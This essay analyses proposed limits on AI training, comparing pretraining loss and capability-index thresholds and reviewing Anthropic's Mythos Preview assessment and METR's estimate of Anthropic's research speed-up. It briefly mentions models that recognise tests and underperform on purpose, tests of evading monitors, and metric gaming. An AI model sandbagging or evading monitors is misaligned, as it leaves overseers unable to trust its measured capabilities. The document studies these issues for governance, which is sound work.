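A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was 12 points more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

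A cautious regulator could still have wanted to stop GPT-4.5, because a model that predicts text better is a better starting point for reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3 if OpenAI had trained it in the same way. But this doesn't justify a limit that lets o3 through.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among 19 open-weight models, the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress (the 95% interval for the remaining pace is 35% to 75% of the current one). Ivanov notes that halving it might still be worthwhile. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers would put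 more effort into reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate loss. Under a limit, developers benefit from making a model look weak, which is often easier than getting the high score that a release condition rewards. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero.

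Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other splits it into 180, its loss per token is 0.65, which would already be past Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that this was easy to do. The companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, which they currently do not do.

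Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push work towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This is a good reason to expect some added risk, but it doesn't show how much, or whether better environments would remove it.

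### The role of the other measurements

Pachocki never proposed a limit on loss alone, so Kaplan's figures count most strongly against a version of the proposal that OpenAI did not make. But Pachocki didn't name the other measurements or explain how to combine them, and according to Davidmanheim, OpenAI staff said that they weren't making a specific proposal. The way of combining them could decide everything. Suppose the limits are a loss of 0.89 and a capability index of 145:

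| | Crosses the loss limit | Crosses the index limit | Stopped if either is enough | Stopped only if both are crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| o3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

One rule requires developers to stop both models, and the other allows them to continue with both. A company could therefore agree to "loss and other measurements" while committing to almost nothing.

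Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability index avoids the main objection to loss because evaluators calculate it after reinforcement learning, but the other two objections still apply to it.

A developer who wanted a lower index could test its model with less time to think, or leave out the benchmarks on which the model does best. A model that recognised a test could also do badly on purpose. A limit on the index would also shift effort towards abilities that benchmarks barely measure, such as judging which experiments are worth running. Davidmanheim considers loss harder to game than most alternatives, though easy to distort deliberately. Loss is also available earlier, before a company has spent months on reinforcement learning.

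Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit an input, the computation that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. Their limit would apply to a company's total computation for this work, which is wiser than limiting each model. Kaplan revealed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a per-model limit at that level would have missed them.

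### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has already used a capability index in a safety decision. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, it had to judge whether the model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. One sign of this would be AI doubling the pace of progress.

Anthropic plotted its best models' index scores over time, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that scores are rising twice as fast as before. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, lists the result for three choices of where the later line begins:

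| Later line begins at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio depends almost entirely on one new model, whose score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Any limit near the top of the scale will have this problem until evaluators write harder tests. Anthropic also warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score.

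The index showed that progress had sped up, but not why. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace:

- Interviews with staff traced the identifiable gains to human research, without much help from earlier models.
- The trend reflected the work that went into Mythos Preview, so it couldn't show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up later work.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computation, and Anthropic calculated an overall effect below two.
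- Early reports of major discoveries by the model had turned out to be smaller than they first seemed.

The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. It gave the most weight to its daily experience that the model couldn't replace its researchers, especially senior ones.

This was a sensible way to use an index, because Anthropic investigated a surprising score instead of treating it as decisive. But the company had an interest in the result and could not publish its most direct evidence. It acknowledged that the interviews were the part it could least substantiate in public, though outside reviewers received more detail about them.

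### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR took no payment, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use.

METR's main estimate from the capability index was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. That could mean the method had understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that Anthropic tunes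 its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

The choice of models also affects the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. That explanation fails once the analysis includes models Anthropic kept for internal use. An outsider with only published scores could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even with correct arithmetic.

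METR combined the index with other evidence and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, because quick experiments can still wait for computing time or lead nowhere. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is too close to the threshold of 2 to be sure whether Anthropic had crossed it.

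Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, so the assessment is much stronger evidence than a statement from Anthropic alone, though weaker than an assessment that a second group could repeat.

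The access did expose a difference between what Anthropic knew and what it had published. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was a defensible reading of its estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to 2.

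### Rules for setting a limit

A limit should use several measures with different weaknesses, and the people who set it should decide beforehand how to combine them. For a safety limit, crossing the threshold on any one measure should at least trigger a review, but it should not automatically stop a project, because each added measure creates another chance of a false alarm.

Outside evaluators need access to unreleased models and to every test result, including the ones a company would prefer not to publish. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Secrecy about methods may be reasonable, but the evaluators should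 always be free to say whether a company has crossed a limit and how confident they are.

Developers should act before the estimate reaches the limit. METR's interval around 1.9 extended up to 2.8, about 1.5 times the estimate. If later intervals are similar in proportion, a company that wants to be confident of staying below 2 has to act when its estimate reaches about 1.4. The margin can shrink as the measurements improve, so the company has a reason to pay for better ones.

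Finally, every limit needs a review date. If progress is now twice as fast, as much can change in six months as used to change in a year. A new training method should prompt an earlier review, because it can stop a score from tracking the ability it used to track. Reinforcement learning had this effect on loss between GPT-4o and o3.
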